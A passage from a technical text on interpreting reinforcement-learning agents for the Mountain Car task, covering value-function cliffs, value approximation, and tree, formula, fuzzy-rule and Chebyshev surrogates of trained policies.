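|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the floor to the right, too slowly | −0.52 | 0.036 | 91 |
| Turning on the right-hand slope | −0.21 | 0 | 76 |
| Crossing the floor to the left | −0.52 | −0.036 | 60 |
| Turning on the left-hand slope | −1.05 | 0 | 41 |
| Crossing the floor to the right again | −0.52 | 0.052 | 23 |
| At the flag | 0.50 | 0.038 | 0 |

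On a plot with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, this drive spirals clockwise outwards around the valley floor, and the surface gets lower all the way round, like a ramp. After one full turn, the car is back at the same position and moving in the same direction, but 68 steps closer to the flag.

The upper and lower turns of the ramp meet at a cliff, whose high edge forms a ridge. The cliff follows the energy thresholds from the previous section. It runs from the hardest point on the right-hand slope, near position 0.39, back across the valley floor at a velocity of about 0.037, and round to position −0.85 on the left-hand slope.

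Two states that are almost indistinguishable on the plot can differ by 39 steps and call for opposite actions. Suppose two cars are at the valley floor, one moving right at 0.036 and the other at 0.038. The faster car should hold full power to the right and will reach the goal in about 52 steps. The slower car needs about 91. If it also pushed right, it would stall below the hardest point and roll back, so it does better to brake at once and prepare for another swing.

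On Gymnasium's hill, the cliff in the value function is a very steep slope. A car with barely enough speed almost stops near position 0.39 before the engine gets it over, so a little extra speed saves a lot of time. The trip takes about 60 steps for a car crossing the valley floor at a speed of 0.0375, 52 at 0.038 and 39 at 0.040. A plot that samples 100 velocities spaces them 0.0014 apart, which is too coarse to show most of this change, so the slope looks like a sudden jump.

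The agent's approximator may not be able to represent the cliff sharply. Sutton used *tile coding*, in which each of ten overlapping grids contributes one learned number to a Q-value. On Gymnasium's ranges, a tile would be about 0.016 wide in velocity. Our two cars differ by only 0.002 in velocity, so on average they would share a tile in about nine of the ten grids. Almost the whole 39-step difference would then have to come from the one remaining grid. A rounded cliff in an agent's plot may therefore result from the approximator's resolution, even if the agent has had plenty of experience on both sides.

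### The dispute over value approximation

The cliff was already a problem in the 1990s, when researchers disagreed about whether agents could reliably learn surfaces with cliffs. Boyan and Moore replaced the table in value iteration, the backwards computation from the flag, with a fitted function. In each round, they computed improved values for a sample of states, fitted a smooth function to them, and used that function to compute the next round's values. They tried polynomials, a neural network and *local weighted regression*, which fits a separate small model around each query point.

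They distinguished four outcomes. In good convergence, the fitted function was accurate at every round. In lucky convergence, the intermediate functions were wrong but the final policy was optimal. The process could also settle on a poor answer, or it could diverge, with small errors growing from round to round.

Boyan and Moore's simplest example was a square world in which the agent takes short steps towards one corner. The correct cost there is a tilted plane, which even a linear function can represent exactly. But after a few rounds, the surface is flat nearly everywhere and slopes down only near the goal, because information about the goal has not spread further yet. A quadratic function can't be flat in the middle and bend down at one corner without also dipping at the opposite corner. On the next round, states near that false dip appeared to have low costs, so the dip deepened. The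 final policy sent the agent away from the goal. Linear regression did produce the optimal policy after more than 500 rounds, but Boyan and Moore attributed this to luck.

On one version of Mountain Car, local weighted regression converged well, while a neural network with 80 hidden units diverged. Three-dimensional plots of the value function made the failure obvious, because the heights no longer corresponded to any possible number of steps. A policy score would have shown that the car failed, but not that the value estimates were diverging.

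Local approximators can also diverge. Locally weighted regression did so on another of their tasks, a square world with costly puddles, even though it could fit the final cost surface almost perfectly. An algorithm may therefore fail to learn a value function that its approximator can represent.

Boyan and Moore's remedy, Grow-Support, starts at the goal and works outwards. It adds a state to the training set only after a simulated run from that state has confirmed its estimated value. On the car task, the neural network now learned a policy that was optimal within the accepted states. After 14 rounds, the algorithm had still left out 50 states near the cliff. Grow-Support thus identifies where its value function is unreliable, which a conventional training run does not do.

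Sutton, who succeeded on the same tasks with tile coding, also argued against using complete drives to set values. An agent can learn from the final outcome of a drive, from its own estimate one step later, or from a mixture of the two. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the mixture, and at $\lambda=1$ the agent learns only from outcomes. On Mountain Car and the puddle world, performance was worst at $\lambda=1$. The Mountain Car comparison counted steps over the first 20 episodes, so it measures how quickly an agent improves rather than how accurate its values eventually become.

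Sutton's earliest Mountain Car plot comes from step 428, before the car had reached the flag. Every estimate began at 0 and every step carried a penalty of 1, so any height on the plotted surface reflected where the car had collected penalties, not how far it was from the flag. Plots of half-trained agents can have a convincing shape long before they contain the information a reader expects.

Sutton changed both the approximator and the way the agent gathered experience, so the success doesn't show which change mattered more. Theory from the same period explains part of the difference. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved convergence for a class of approximators that includes k-nearest-neighbour, which predicts the average of the closest stored examples. If every stored value is within 5 steps of the correct one, their average is too, apart from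 the error of averaging different states. A quadratic or a neural network can extrapolate, which may turn an error of 5 into an error of 10 that carries into the next round.

The wider question was still open in 2020, when Young and Sutton called the theory "fundamentally incomplete" in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*. They discuss policy oscillation, among other problems, in which training cycles between policies indefinitely instead of settling on one. An explanation of such an agent applies only to the saved version. Even without a proven cycle, longer training can make an agent worse. Kundu's CartPole agent averaged 495.3 after 100,000 training steps and 275.7 after a million.

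### How wrong values can produce good driving

A DQN agent chooses the action with the largest Q-value, so only the differences between Q-values affect its driving. If every Q-value is 40 too low, the agent drives the same way, though its value plot is wrong everywhere. Even if the errors differ between actions, the agent still chooses the best action in a state as long as each Q-value is off by less than half the *action gap*, the difference between the true Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

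Action gaps in Mountain Car are small compared with the values themselves. A car crossing the floor to the right at a velocity of 0.046 needs about 28 more steps to reach the goal. Pushing left for one step instead of right leaves it 0.002 slower and adds about two steps. An agent can therefore choose badly even when its estimates are accurate to within 2 steps, whereas overestimating the steps remaining by 20 for every action would not change its choices.

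The direction of an error can matter too. Suppose an agent chooses actions by looking one step ahead with its value function, and all its values are 40 too high except at the flag, where the value is 0 by definition. One step from the flag, the correct value is −1 but the agent's estimate is 39, so staying on the hill seems better than finishing, and the agent avoids the flag if it can. If the values were 40 too low, finishing would look even more attractive and the policy wouldn't change.

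The location of an error matters as much as its size, because some states on the plot can never occur in an episode. A car at position 0.4 rolling left at 0.06 per step would have been at about 0.52 two steps earlier, past the flag, so the episode would already have ended. A network's output for such states is extrapolation, and correcting it would not change how the car drives in any episode. Readers may still notice that corner of the plot first, since networks often produce strange values far from their training data.

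Errors in the value estimates are harder to judge for states that the agent could reach but has not visited. During training, the agent tends to visit states whose values it overestimates and then correct those estimates, but it stays away from states whose values it underestimates, so those errors remain. The agent can therefore miss a faster route to the flag, and nothing in its drives will show that the route exists.

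It therefore makes sense to plot the visited states on the value surface and check the visited and unvisited regions separately. In the visited region, one can run the simulator from a sample of states and compare the actual number of steps with the estimate, which tests how well the agent predicts its own performance. In the unvisited region, the reference solution is a better comparison because it can show whether the agent has missed a faster way to the goal.

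### Copying a Q-function into trees

A plot suffices for two variables, but several researchers have tried to put value functions into forms that would also work with more. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, fitted trees to the Q-values of a DQN agent and used Mountain Car as one of their tests. A *linear model U-tree* divides the state space with yes-or-no questions about position and velocity. Each final region, or leaf, has its own linear formula,

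$$Q(x,v)=w_0+w_1x+w_2v,$$

and there is a separate tree for each action. The trees learn from a stream of states, actions and Q-values as follows:

1. Send each new example down the tree to its leaf.
2. Adjust that leaf's three weights to reduce the squared error.
3. If the error doesn't improve enough, split the leaf at the position or velocity that leaves the least variation in Q-values on each side.
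4. Repeat with the next batch.

Liu and colleagues trained their trees either on examples from the agent's whole training history or on examples from active play, meaning runs that used the finished agent's Q-values. They compared the trees with older methods on fidelity to the Q-values and on how well each tree drove the car.

| Model | Mean error in Q-values | Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
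| The DQN agent itself | – | – | −126.4 |
| M5 tree with linear leaves | 0.18 | 240 | −178.7 |
| M5 tree with constant leaves | 0.27 | 780 | −200.0 |
| CART tree with constant leaves | 0.28 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
| Linear model U-tree, training history | 0.47 | 621 | −154.6 |
| Linear model U-tree, active play | 0.48 | 453 | −149.9 |

The M5 tree with linear leaves had the smallest error but drove far worse than either U-tree. The M5 tree with constant leaves was wrong by only about a quarter of a step on average and never reached the flag. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training history, which contains many poor early drives. The older methods fit these drives as closely as the good ones, while the U-trees fit recent examples more closely.

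The structure of the trees may also have contributed. The CART tree treats the action as another input, and the M5 trees probably do the same. If such a tree has constant leaves, it gives all three actions the same Q-value in any region where it hasn't split on the action. The overall error can still be tiny, because the true Q-values differ so little between actions, but the tree's output doesn't show which action is best there. Using a separate tree for each action avoids these built-in ties.

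Even the best U-tree took about 23 steps longer than the agent it imitated, so its rules describe a noticeably different policy. With 453 leaves, it is also too large to understand as a whole. Liu and colleagues instead extracted individual rules. One says that when the car is moving very slowly up the left-hand hill, the best action is to push right. Another says that when it is moving left faster near the top of that hill, the best action is to keep pushing left. The first rule brakes the car before it turns around, which the fastest runs require and the velocity rule would miss.

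They also ranked the inputs by influence on the tree, scoring velocity at 377 and position at 171. Some of this difference may come from the units. The measure multiplies each split's reduction in variance by a factor between 1 and 2, which is larger when the input has a large weight in the formula. Velocity has a range of only 0.14, against 1.8 for position, so it needs larger weights to have the same effect. If the inputs were unscaled and this factor was near 2 for velocity and near 1 for position, the scores without it would be about 188 and 171.

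Green and Sheppard (2024) followed up on this method by asking whether trees copy some agents better than others. They added random noise to the Q-values of two Mountain Car agents until each drove worse, and called the agent that tolerated more noise the more robust one. They then trained U-trees on both agents, with and without two kinds of pruning. They measured a tree's error as the median difference between its Q-values and the agent's.

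| Agent copied | Agent's return | Trees' error in Q-values | Trees' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less robust | −146.5 | 131 to 158 | −200 |
| More robust | −141.3 | 462 to 497 | −153 to −155 |

The trees with the smaller errors never got the car to the flag, even though those with the larger errors controlled it almost as well as the agent did. In most cases, pruning after training removed about a fifth of the leaves without a significant effect on performance. Green and Sheppard suggest that a tree's small mistakes carry the car into states that the less robust agent had never learned to handle.

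Green and Sheppard used a discount factor of 0.99, so every correct Q-value lies between −100 and 0. An error of nearly 500 means that Q-values from the tree, the agent or both fell outside that range. The thresholds published for the noise test imply that the agents tolerated noise of roughly ±76 and ±109 on each Q-value. Correct Q-values for different actions usually differ by only a few steps, so noise that large would have made the driving almost random. The agents' own Q-values were therefore probably spread much too widely, though both agents drove competently.

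This also weakens the comparison between the two agents. Doubling all of an agent's Q-values leaves its policy unchanged, but it doubles both the noise the agent can tolerate and the error of a tree that copies it with the same relative accuracy. The "more robust" agent may just have had larger Q-values. Dividing both measures by each agent's typical action gap before comparing them would remove this effect. The proposed link between robustness and good copies is plausible but not well established, because there was only one pair of agents per task and the results on Acrobot were mixed.

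### Putting actions, values and movement in one tree

*TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021) starts from observed behaviour instead of the agent's Q-values. It records states, actions and rewards as the agent acts, then grows a single tree in which each leaf predicts the agent's action, the return that follows, and the change in state over the next step. The tree also records how often the agent moves from one leaf to another, so a user can trace likely routes through the state space.

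To choose a split, the algorithm measures how much each candidate would reduce disagreement about the action, variation in the return, and variation in the movement. It divides each reduction by the corresponding variation in the whole dataset, so that the units don't matter, and adds the results using weights chosen by the user. The result is an ordinary policy tree if all the weight is on the action, and a value function if it is all on the return.

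Bewley and Lawry tested this on a flat road with walls at both ends, where the state is again a position and a velocity and the agent can only accelerate slightly left or right. They computed optimal policies for four different reward schemes and grew trees of up to 200 leaves from 10,000 observations each. With equal weights on action, movement and return, the trees eventually predicted actions and movement almost as well as specialised trees. They predicted returns less well, because return often varies within a region where the action stays the same. A weight of 0.6 on return and 0.2 on each of the others gave a better balance.

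Mountain Car should produce the same conflict, although Bewley and Lawry didn't test it. A fast car moving right should push right all the way to the flag, so one large leaf could describe the action even though the steps to go fall from about 50 to 0. The cliff adds another difficulty because it is curved and the tree's splits run parallel to the axes, so the tree has to approximate it with a staircase of small leaves. A leaf that straddles the cliff might predict 70 steps for states that need about 50 or about 90.

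TripleTree bases its value plot on the returns the agent actually obtained, so the plot can't reproduce a critic's errors. Comparing the plot with the critic's estimates would show where those estimates are wrong. TripleTree can also colour each leaf by the density of its observations, which separates the states the agent often visits from the rest. On the road task, two of the four policies spent most of their time in narrow arcs.

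Bewley and Lawry applied the method to LunarLander, a larger task, growing a tree with 450 leaves from 100,000 observations of a high-scoring agent. The tree showed that the agent obtained lower returns when approaching from the right, although the task is symmetric. This weakness would not be visible in an average score. From the right, the agent took wider curves and sometimes missed the landing zone, then shuffled along the ground to reach it.

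### Writing the value function as a formula

A formula can be much shorter than a tree. *Symbolic regression* searches for one by combining variables, constants and operations, usually through a process modelled on evolution. Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019), in *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to find value functions from a known model of the task. The target is a formula $V$ that satisfies the Bellman equation,

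$$V(s)=\max_a\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'_a)\bigr],$$

which requires the value of a state to equal the best immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. One of their methods follows value iteration with formulas in place of a table, another alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and a third searches for a solution to the equation directly.

These methods were tested on controlling velocity under friction, swinging up one-link and two-link pendulums, and moving an object with magnets. The formulas led to good policies and needed far fewer parameters than neural networks. An engineer can also differentiate a formula or study how the controlled system behaves near a given point, which is difficult with a tree.

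None of the four tasks was Mountain Car, where the cliff would be hard for the method to fit. A short, smooth formula would tend to round off the cliff, so its estimates would be worst where the agent has to choose between continuing and braking for another swing. At a floor speed of 0.038, braking by mistake adds about 39 steps. A formula with a low average error could still lead to this mistake, so anyone who tries the method on Mountain Car should report the error near the cliff separately.

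A policy can also behave badly even when its value function is easy to read. Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška (2017), in *Optimal control via reinforcement learning with symbolic policy approximation*, found that policies taken directly from an approximated value function gave a robot arm jerky commands and left it slightly off its target. When they fitted a formula to the policy instead, control was smoother and performance was at least as good.

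## Turning a policy into rules, trees and formulas

The previous section covered trees and formulas that describe what an agent expects, and this one covers those that describe what it does. Describing a Mountain Car policy means dividing the plot of position and velocity into areas where the car pushes left and areas where it pushes right. Researchers get readable descriptions either by training an agent and fitting a simpler surrogate to its actions, or by searching directly for a readable policy that performs well. With direct search there is no separate agent to misdescribe, but the resulting policy explains how to solve the task, not how any particular network solves it.

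### Imitating a trained agent

The basic form of imitation is *behavioural cloning*:

1. Run the trained agent and record its state and action at every step.
2. Fit a simple model that predicts the action from the state.
3. Let the model drive the car and compare its return with the agent's.

The first step is the weak one because the data cover only states that the agent visits. After a mistake, the surrogate may take the car into states missing from the data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose a surrogate has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step drive. If its first mistake put the car off course for the rest of the drive, the car would spend an average of 37 steps off course. If the car instead recovered from each mistake and lost 2 steps each time, it would lose an average of 2 steps per drive.

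The DAgger method reduces this drift. It lets the surrogate drive, queries the original agent for its action in each state the surrogate reached, adds those actions to the data and refits the surrogate. VIPER applies the same idea to decision trees. Both methods need an agent that can still be queried. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli avoided this requirement in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* by using a fixed set of recorded drives.

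Their surrogate gives each possible action a score, which is a weighted sum of position and velocity, and turns the scores into probabilities. To train it, they use the agent's *advantage function*, $A(s,a)=q(s,a)-v(s)$, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. The surrogate's weights $\theta$ are chosen to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\Bigr]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\sum_a\bigl(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

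where $\pi_E$ is the agent's policy and the averages run over the recorded states. The second term is plain imitation. The first gives more weight to decisions that affect the return, which helps when the surrogate is too simple to copy everything. The constant $\eta$ sets the balance.

On Mountain Car with 50 force levels, the linear surrogate performed about as well as the DQN agent when trained by imitation alone. On a pendulum-balancing task with 100 actions, adding the advantage term raised the average return and made it more consistent. Dispoto and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors, which compound quickly in the pendulum task but have little effect in Mountain Car.

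The physics supports this explanation. An upright pole is unstable, so a small tilt grows unless the controller corrects it, and a fall ends the episode. The car sits in a valley, and if it pushes the wrong way for one step, it loses a little energy that it can regain on the same swing. In the continuous version, where the return is near 100, a wasted full-force push subtracts 0.1 points and making up for it subtracts about another 0.1. Choosing the neighbouring force level matters even less, because the levels are only 4% of full force apart.

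The pendulum experiment also differed in that Dispoto and colleagues passed the action through a sine function covering two full cycles, so several action labels produce the same force. Plain imitation penalises a surrogate for choosing a different label with the same effect, while the advantage term does not. Some of the advantage term's benefit in the pendulum task may therefore come from the duplicated actions. Repeating the experiment without the sine function would test this.

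The linear surrogate has 100 weights, one for position and one for velocity for each of the 50 actions. Dispoto and colleagues link the high position weights of the first actions to pushing left to build momentum, and the last action to pushing right once the car has gained it. Adding the same number to all 50 position weights leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so a weight can be interpreted only relative to those of other actions. If pushing left has a higher position weight than pushing right, it becomes more likely relative to pushing right as the car moves right.

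### Copying an agent into a tree and pruning it

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) run a trained network to collect states and actions, fit a decision tree with up to 1,024 leaves to this data, and then prune the tree. Their ten tasks include both the standard and the continuous version of Mountain Car. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation for the five classic-control tasks before pruning.

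| Task | Trained agent | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, standard | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |

The standard Mountain Car tree does far better than the U-trees in the previous section, which averaged about −150 at best, partly because the agent it copies is better. Ringer and Tokic also copy the agent's actions instead of its Q-values, so the tree doesn't need extra leaves for areas where the value changes but the best action stays the same.

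Mountain Car trees never grew beyond 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048, but that is still a lot for a policy with three actions and two inputs. The tree needs a staircase of small leaves wherever the boundary between pushing left and pushing right slopes, as with the cliff in the value function.

Ringer and Tokic use four operations to make trees smaller:

- *Subtree collapsing* merges two neighbouring leaves with the same action. It never changes the policy, so they apply it after every other operation.
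- *Max-depth pruning* cuts off everything below a chosen depth and replaces it with the most common action there.
- *Max-impurity pruning* stops splitting where one action already dominates. It measures the mixture by $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of examples with action $k$.
- *Decision-tree adaptive constrained pruning* (DACP) removes the parts that the policy uses least, as long as the return stays high enough.

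Max-impurity pruning is particularly risky on Mountain Car. If 95% of the examples in a branch push right and 5% push left, the impurity is only 0.095. A threshold of 0.1 would reduce the whole branch to "push right", even though the 5% might be the braking that makes the agent faster than the velocity rule.

DACP also starts with rarely used branches, but it checks the effect of each cut:

1. Run the tree and count how often each node is visited.
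2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes and measure the return again.
3. Keep the change if the return is above a minimum. Otherwise, split the batch in half and test each half separately.
4. Collapse redundant leaves, count again and repeat.
5. When no more nodes can go, retry those that failed earlier, and stop if they fail again.

Braking takes up roughly 8 of the 102 steps in OpenMDAO's fastest drive, so a visit count would put the braking nodes among the first candidates for removal. The check on the return prevents their removal.

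How well it protects them depends on the minimum. With $R_0$ for the original return and $R_{i-1}$ for the return after the previous cut, the minimum is

$$R_{\min,i}=\min\bigl(\max(R_{i-1}-\delta|R_0|,\;R_0-(1-\phi)|R_0|),\;R_0-\delta|R_0|\bigr).$$

Here $\delta$ limits the loss from one cut, and $\phi$ limits the total loss by setting a floor on the return. With $R_0=-102$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\phi=0.8$, the first cut may lower the return to −107.1, and later cuts may lower it to −122.4. That is worse than the velocity rule, which averages −119.5 and needs only two leaves, one for each direction of motion. The floor for pruning a Mountain Car tree should therefore be above −119.5. The method's pseudocode takes the lower of the two limits instead of the higher, so a program that follows it literally has no floor.

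Across the ten tasks, returns generally fell as the trees shrank, slowly at first and then sharply. DACP did best on most tasks. Occasionally a smaller tree had higher returns, as on Acrobot, which Ringer and Tokic suggest may be due to overfitting in the original tree. On the continuous version of LunarLander, a tree with 116 leaves had an average return of 137.9, but after further pruning to 32 leaves it averaged 206.4. The standard deviations were 164 and 91, so much of this difference could be noise. Such noise also makes DACP less reliable at identifying harmless cuts.

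### Searching for a readable policy directly

Direct search needs no agent to imitate. The researcher chooses a readable form, such as a few rules or a short equation, and generates many candidate policies. Each candidate drives the car from a set of starting states and receives a score. The search then varies the best candidates and tests the new versions. The score reflects the states each candidate reaches when it controls the car, so drift is not a problem.

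The drives can take place in the real simulator or in a learned model of it. Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017) used a learned model in *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies* because operators of industrial plants can't run bad policies on real machines. They recorded random driving from rest at positions all along the track, then trained neural networks to predict the next position, velocity and reward. The varied starting positions matter because random driving from the valley floor would almost never reach the flag.

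Their policy consists of two *fuzzy rules*. An ordinary rule either applies or doesn't, but a fuzzy rule applies to a degree. Rule $i$ applies most strongly at a centre $(c_{i,x},c_{i,v})$ and less with distance from it:

$$m_i(x,v)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{(x-c_{i,x})^2}{2\sigma_{i,x}^2}-\frac{(v-c_{i,v})^2}{2\sigma_{i,v}^2}\Bigr),\qquad a=\tanh\Bigl(\alpha\,\frac{m_1o_1+m_2o_2}{m_1+m_2}\Bigr).$$

The force $a$ is a weighted average of the two rules' outputs, $o_1$ and $o_2$, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. Each rule has two centres, two widths and an output, so with $\alpha$ there are 11 numbers to choose. *Particle swarm optimisation* chooses them by moving 100 candidate settings through the space of possible values. Each candidate is drawn towards its own best setting so far and the best setting among its neighbours.

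A simplified case shows what two such rules can express. Suppose the rules have equal widths and outputs of −1 and +1. The weighted average then equals $\tanh(z/2)$, with

$$z=\frac{(c_{2,v}-c_{1,v})(v-\bar v)}{\sigma_v^2}+\frac{(c_{2,x}-c_{1,x})(x-\bar x)}{\sigma_x^2},$$

where $\bar v$ and $\bar x$ lie halfway between the centres. If the rules have the same centre in position, the second term vanishes and the car pushes right whenever its velocity exceeds $\bar v$. With $\bar v=0$, this is a smooth form of the velocity rule. If the position centres differ, the boundary between left and right becomes a sloping line.

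Hein, Hentschel and colleagues found something close to this. The two rules peaked at nearly the same position, so position had little influence, but the policy stopped driving left a little earlier than the velocity rule would. They remark that they could understand its outputs "with some time for consideration", which is a fair assessment because the policy has 11 interacting numbers.

Their version of the task puts the flag at 0.6, allows any force between −1 and 1, and uses a discount factor of about 0.985. With a model trained on only 1,000 recorded steps, ten searches produced policies with an average return of −41.99, compared with −44.87 for a neural-network method given the same data. These returns can't be compared with Gymnasium's because of the discount. A return of −42 corresponds to about 65 steps, and −45 to about 74.

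The search can also exploit errors in a learned model. The models wrongly predicted that the car could hover just below the flag and still collect the best reward, and the search found candidates that exploited this error. This did little harm on Mountain Car. In pole-balancing, fuzzy policies averaged −14.59 on the real task when the models were trained on 1,000 steps, and −1.31 when they were trained on 100,000.

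Hein and colleagues' genetic-programming paper, published the same year, replaces the rules with equations, on nearly the same version of the task. The program starts with random equations and combines parts of the better ones. It also adjusts their constants and adds fresh random equations in every generation. Each equation has a complexity score. Variables, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication cost 1 each, division costs 2, and an if-statement costs 5. The simplest successful policy had a complexity of 1:

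$$a=v.$$

The engine pushes in the direction the car is moving, and pushes harder the faster the car goes. Even this formula depends on the units. In Gymnasium's continuous version, speeds never exceed 0.07, so the same formula would use at most 7% of the available force. The car would never reach the flag, because even from rest at the left wall, the engine would add less than half the energy needed for the climb. Multiplying $v$ by a large enough constant fixes this. A car at rest exactly on the valley floor would still stay there, because neither the engine nor gravity would move it.

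Formulas with a complexity of 5 or more had a median return of −41.8 in the learned model, about 2 steps worse than a neural network's −41.0. The formula $v-cx$, with one constant $c$, has a complexity of 5 and lets the switching velocity vary with position. On the same scale, the network would have a complexity of 1,581.

The same paper tried imitation, fitting equations to 70,000 of the network's actions. On Mountain Car, these equations controlled the car nearly as well as those found by direct search. On the simulated industrial plant, imitation failed completely, so its success on Mountain Car is weak evidence that it works on harder tasks.

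Other searches have used simple controllers instead of rules or evolved equations. Bowyer (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Mountain Car Through the Partitioned Parameterized Policy Approach*, tuned nonlinear feedback policies for the shortest drive. *A General Markov Decision Process Framework for Directly Learning Optimal Control Policies* (2019) reports training a linear and a nonlinear controller on the three-action version. Both approached a return of −110 and far outperformed Q-learning on a 40-by-40 grid, with the nonlinear controller doing better than the linear one.

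A linear controller can't reproduce OpenMDAO's faster drive, which needs a boundary between pushing left and pushing right that isn't straight. The drive starts from rest at position −0.5 with a push to the right. It switches to pushing left near −0.43, while the car is still moving right at about 0.010, and back to pushing right near −0.92, while the car is moving left at about 0.008. A linear controller's boundary is a straight line, so it would have to pass through both switching points. At position −0.5, that line is at a velocity of about 0.008. A car at rest there is below the line, so the controller would start by pushing left instead of right.

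Bishop and colleagues evolved fuzzy rules using two populations side by side, one of ways to divide position and velocity into overlapping fuzzy sets, and one of rule tables. They combined members of both, tested each resulting policy for return and complexity, and kept those with the best trade-offs. Complexity is the number of combinations of a position set and a velocity set for which the table specifies an action. Over 30 runs, returns improved up to a complexity of 5 and not beyond it. The best policy specifies an action for 5 of its 16 combinations.

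| Policy | Size | Return | Version of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (Hein and colleagues, genetic programming) | complexity 1,581 | −41.0 | flag at 0.6, discounted |
| Evolved equations, median | complexity 5 or more | −41.8 | flag at 0.6, discounted |
| Two fuzzy rules, particle swarm | 11 numbers | −41.98 | flag at 0.6, discounted |
| Three fuzzy rules (Bishop and colleagues) | 5 combinations | −96.17 | Gymnasium, two actions |

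### Three evolved rules in plain words

Bishop and colleagues' best policy has three rules. Its position sets are far left, left, right and far right, and its velocity sets are very low, low, high and very high. Velocity is negative when the car moves left, so "low" means rolling left at moderate speed.

| Rule | Position | Velocity | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | low | left |
| B | far left, left or far right | high | right |
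| C | right | very high | right |

For position, "left" is centred between −0.72 and −0.40, around the valley floor, and "right" between −0.30 and 0.02, on the steep part of the right-hand slope. For velocity, "low" is centred between −0.031 and −0.004, and "high" between 0.004 and 0.031. A car's membership in a set falls steadily from 1 at the set's centre to 0 at the centre of the next set. A rule's strength is the smaller of the car's memberships in its position set and its velocity set, and the car follows the direction whose rules have the greater total strength.

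The sets in the rules overlap, and the policy's behavior in the overlaps makes it faster. If the sets had sharp edges, rule A would push left when the car rolls left, and rules B and C would push right when it rolls right, which is almost the velocity rule.

A car at position −0.90 is still rolling left at a speed of 0.008. If "far left" and "left" are centred at positions −1.0 and −0.6, and "low" and "high" at velocities −0.02 and 0.02, the car's position is 0.25 left and 0.75 far left, and its velocity is 0.7 low and 0.3 high. Rule A then has a strength of 0.25 and rule B a strength of 0.3, so the evolved policy pushes right, whereas the velocity rule would still push left. The evolved policy brakes early because rule A weakens as the car leaves the valley floor, while rule B keeps its strength on the far left.

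On the right-hand slope, the car's action can depend on how ties are broken. With "right" centred at −0.1, a car at −0.25 rolling right at 0.004 has a position that is 0.3 left and 0.7 right, and a velocity that is 0.4 low and 0.6 high. Rules A and B tie at a strength of 0.3, and rule C doesn't apply at such a low speed. The published formula picks the direction with the greatest strength but doesn't specify how to break ties. Most software takes the first option, which here is left, so the car brakes. If ties went to the right, the car would keep pushing right and lose time.

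The table compares the two policies region by region, with ties going to the left.

| Where the car is | Velocity rule | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|
| Near the valley floor | switches direction at zero velocity | switches within 0.013 of zero |
| Far left, still rolling left slowly | left | right |
| Far left, rolling right | right | right |
| Lower right-hand slope, rolling right slowly | right | left |
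| Lower right-hand slope, rolling right fast | right | right |
| Upper right-hand slope, rolling right at moderate speed | right | right |
| Upper right-hand slope, rolling back fast | left | no rule applies |

The policy pushes in the direction the car is moving. But on either slope, it starts pushing back towards the valley shortly before the car stops, unless the car is going fast enough to reach the flag. The fastest drive requires this braking. The bend in the boundary also lets the policy push right from rest at −0.5 and left from rest at −0.4. Both are correct, because from −0.4 the car can back far enough up the left-hand slope in one go.

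Bishop and colleagues say the combination is missing from rule B because a car on the steep part of the right-hand slope lacks the momentum to reach the flag by pushing right. This is only roughly true, since a car at position −0.1 needs a speed of about 0.032 to reach the flag, and the evolved policy can start pushing right at lower speeds. The difference probably doesn't affect the score, because good runs from the usual starts stop well before −0.1 on the first swing and pass it much faster on the last.

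The rules don't cover every state. None applies to "very low" velocity, so the policy gives no action when the car is rolling left fast enough. Bishop and colleagues gave any policy that reached an uncovered state the worst possible score of −200, so this one can't have reached any in its 30 test runs. It might reach one from other starting states. The velocity rule is slower but covers every state in which the car is moving.

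### Chebyshev policies

Huber and colleagues' Chebyshev policies, the polynomial policies mentioned earlier, can also have curved boundaries. Chebyshev polynomials are a standard family of functions on the range from −1 to 1. The first two are $T_0(u)=1$ and $T_1(u)=u$, and *Choosing the Collocation Points*, a set of teaching notes on numerical methods, derives the rest from

$$T_{n+1}(u)=2u\,T_n(u)-T_{n-1}(u).$$

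This gives $T_2=2u^2-1$ and $T_3=4u^3-3u$. All Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on that range, so the size of each coefficient limits how much its term can contribute to the action. Their coefficients are also easier to tell apart when fitting than those of ordinary powers such as $u^6$ and $u^8$, which have similar shapes.

For two inputs, the natural construction is to scale position and velocity to the range from −1 to 1 and add up products:

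$$a(x,v)=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n}c_{ij}\,T_i(x)\,T_j(v).$$

Training adjusts the $(n+1)^2$ coefficients $c_{ij}$. With $n=1$, the policy has four coefficients and can represent a linear controller, while with $n=3$ it has 16 and its boundary can bend. Huber and colleagues call their class of policies universal, meaning that with enough terms it can approximate any continuous policy as closely as desired. They replaced neural networks with Chebyshev policies in three training algorithms, including PPO, and tested these policies on further tasks and a physical motion-control system.

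The main result for Chebyshev policies is that they cut regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, by a factor of 4.18 compared with a neural network. This doesn't mean that their return is 4.18 times as high.

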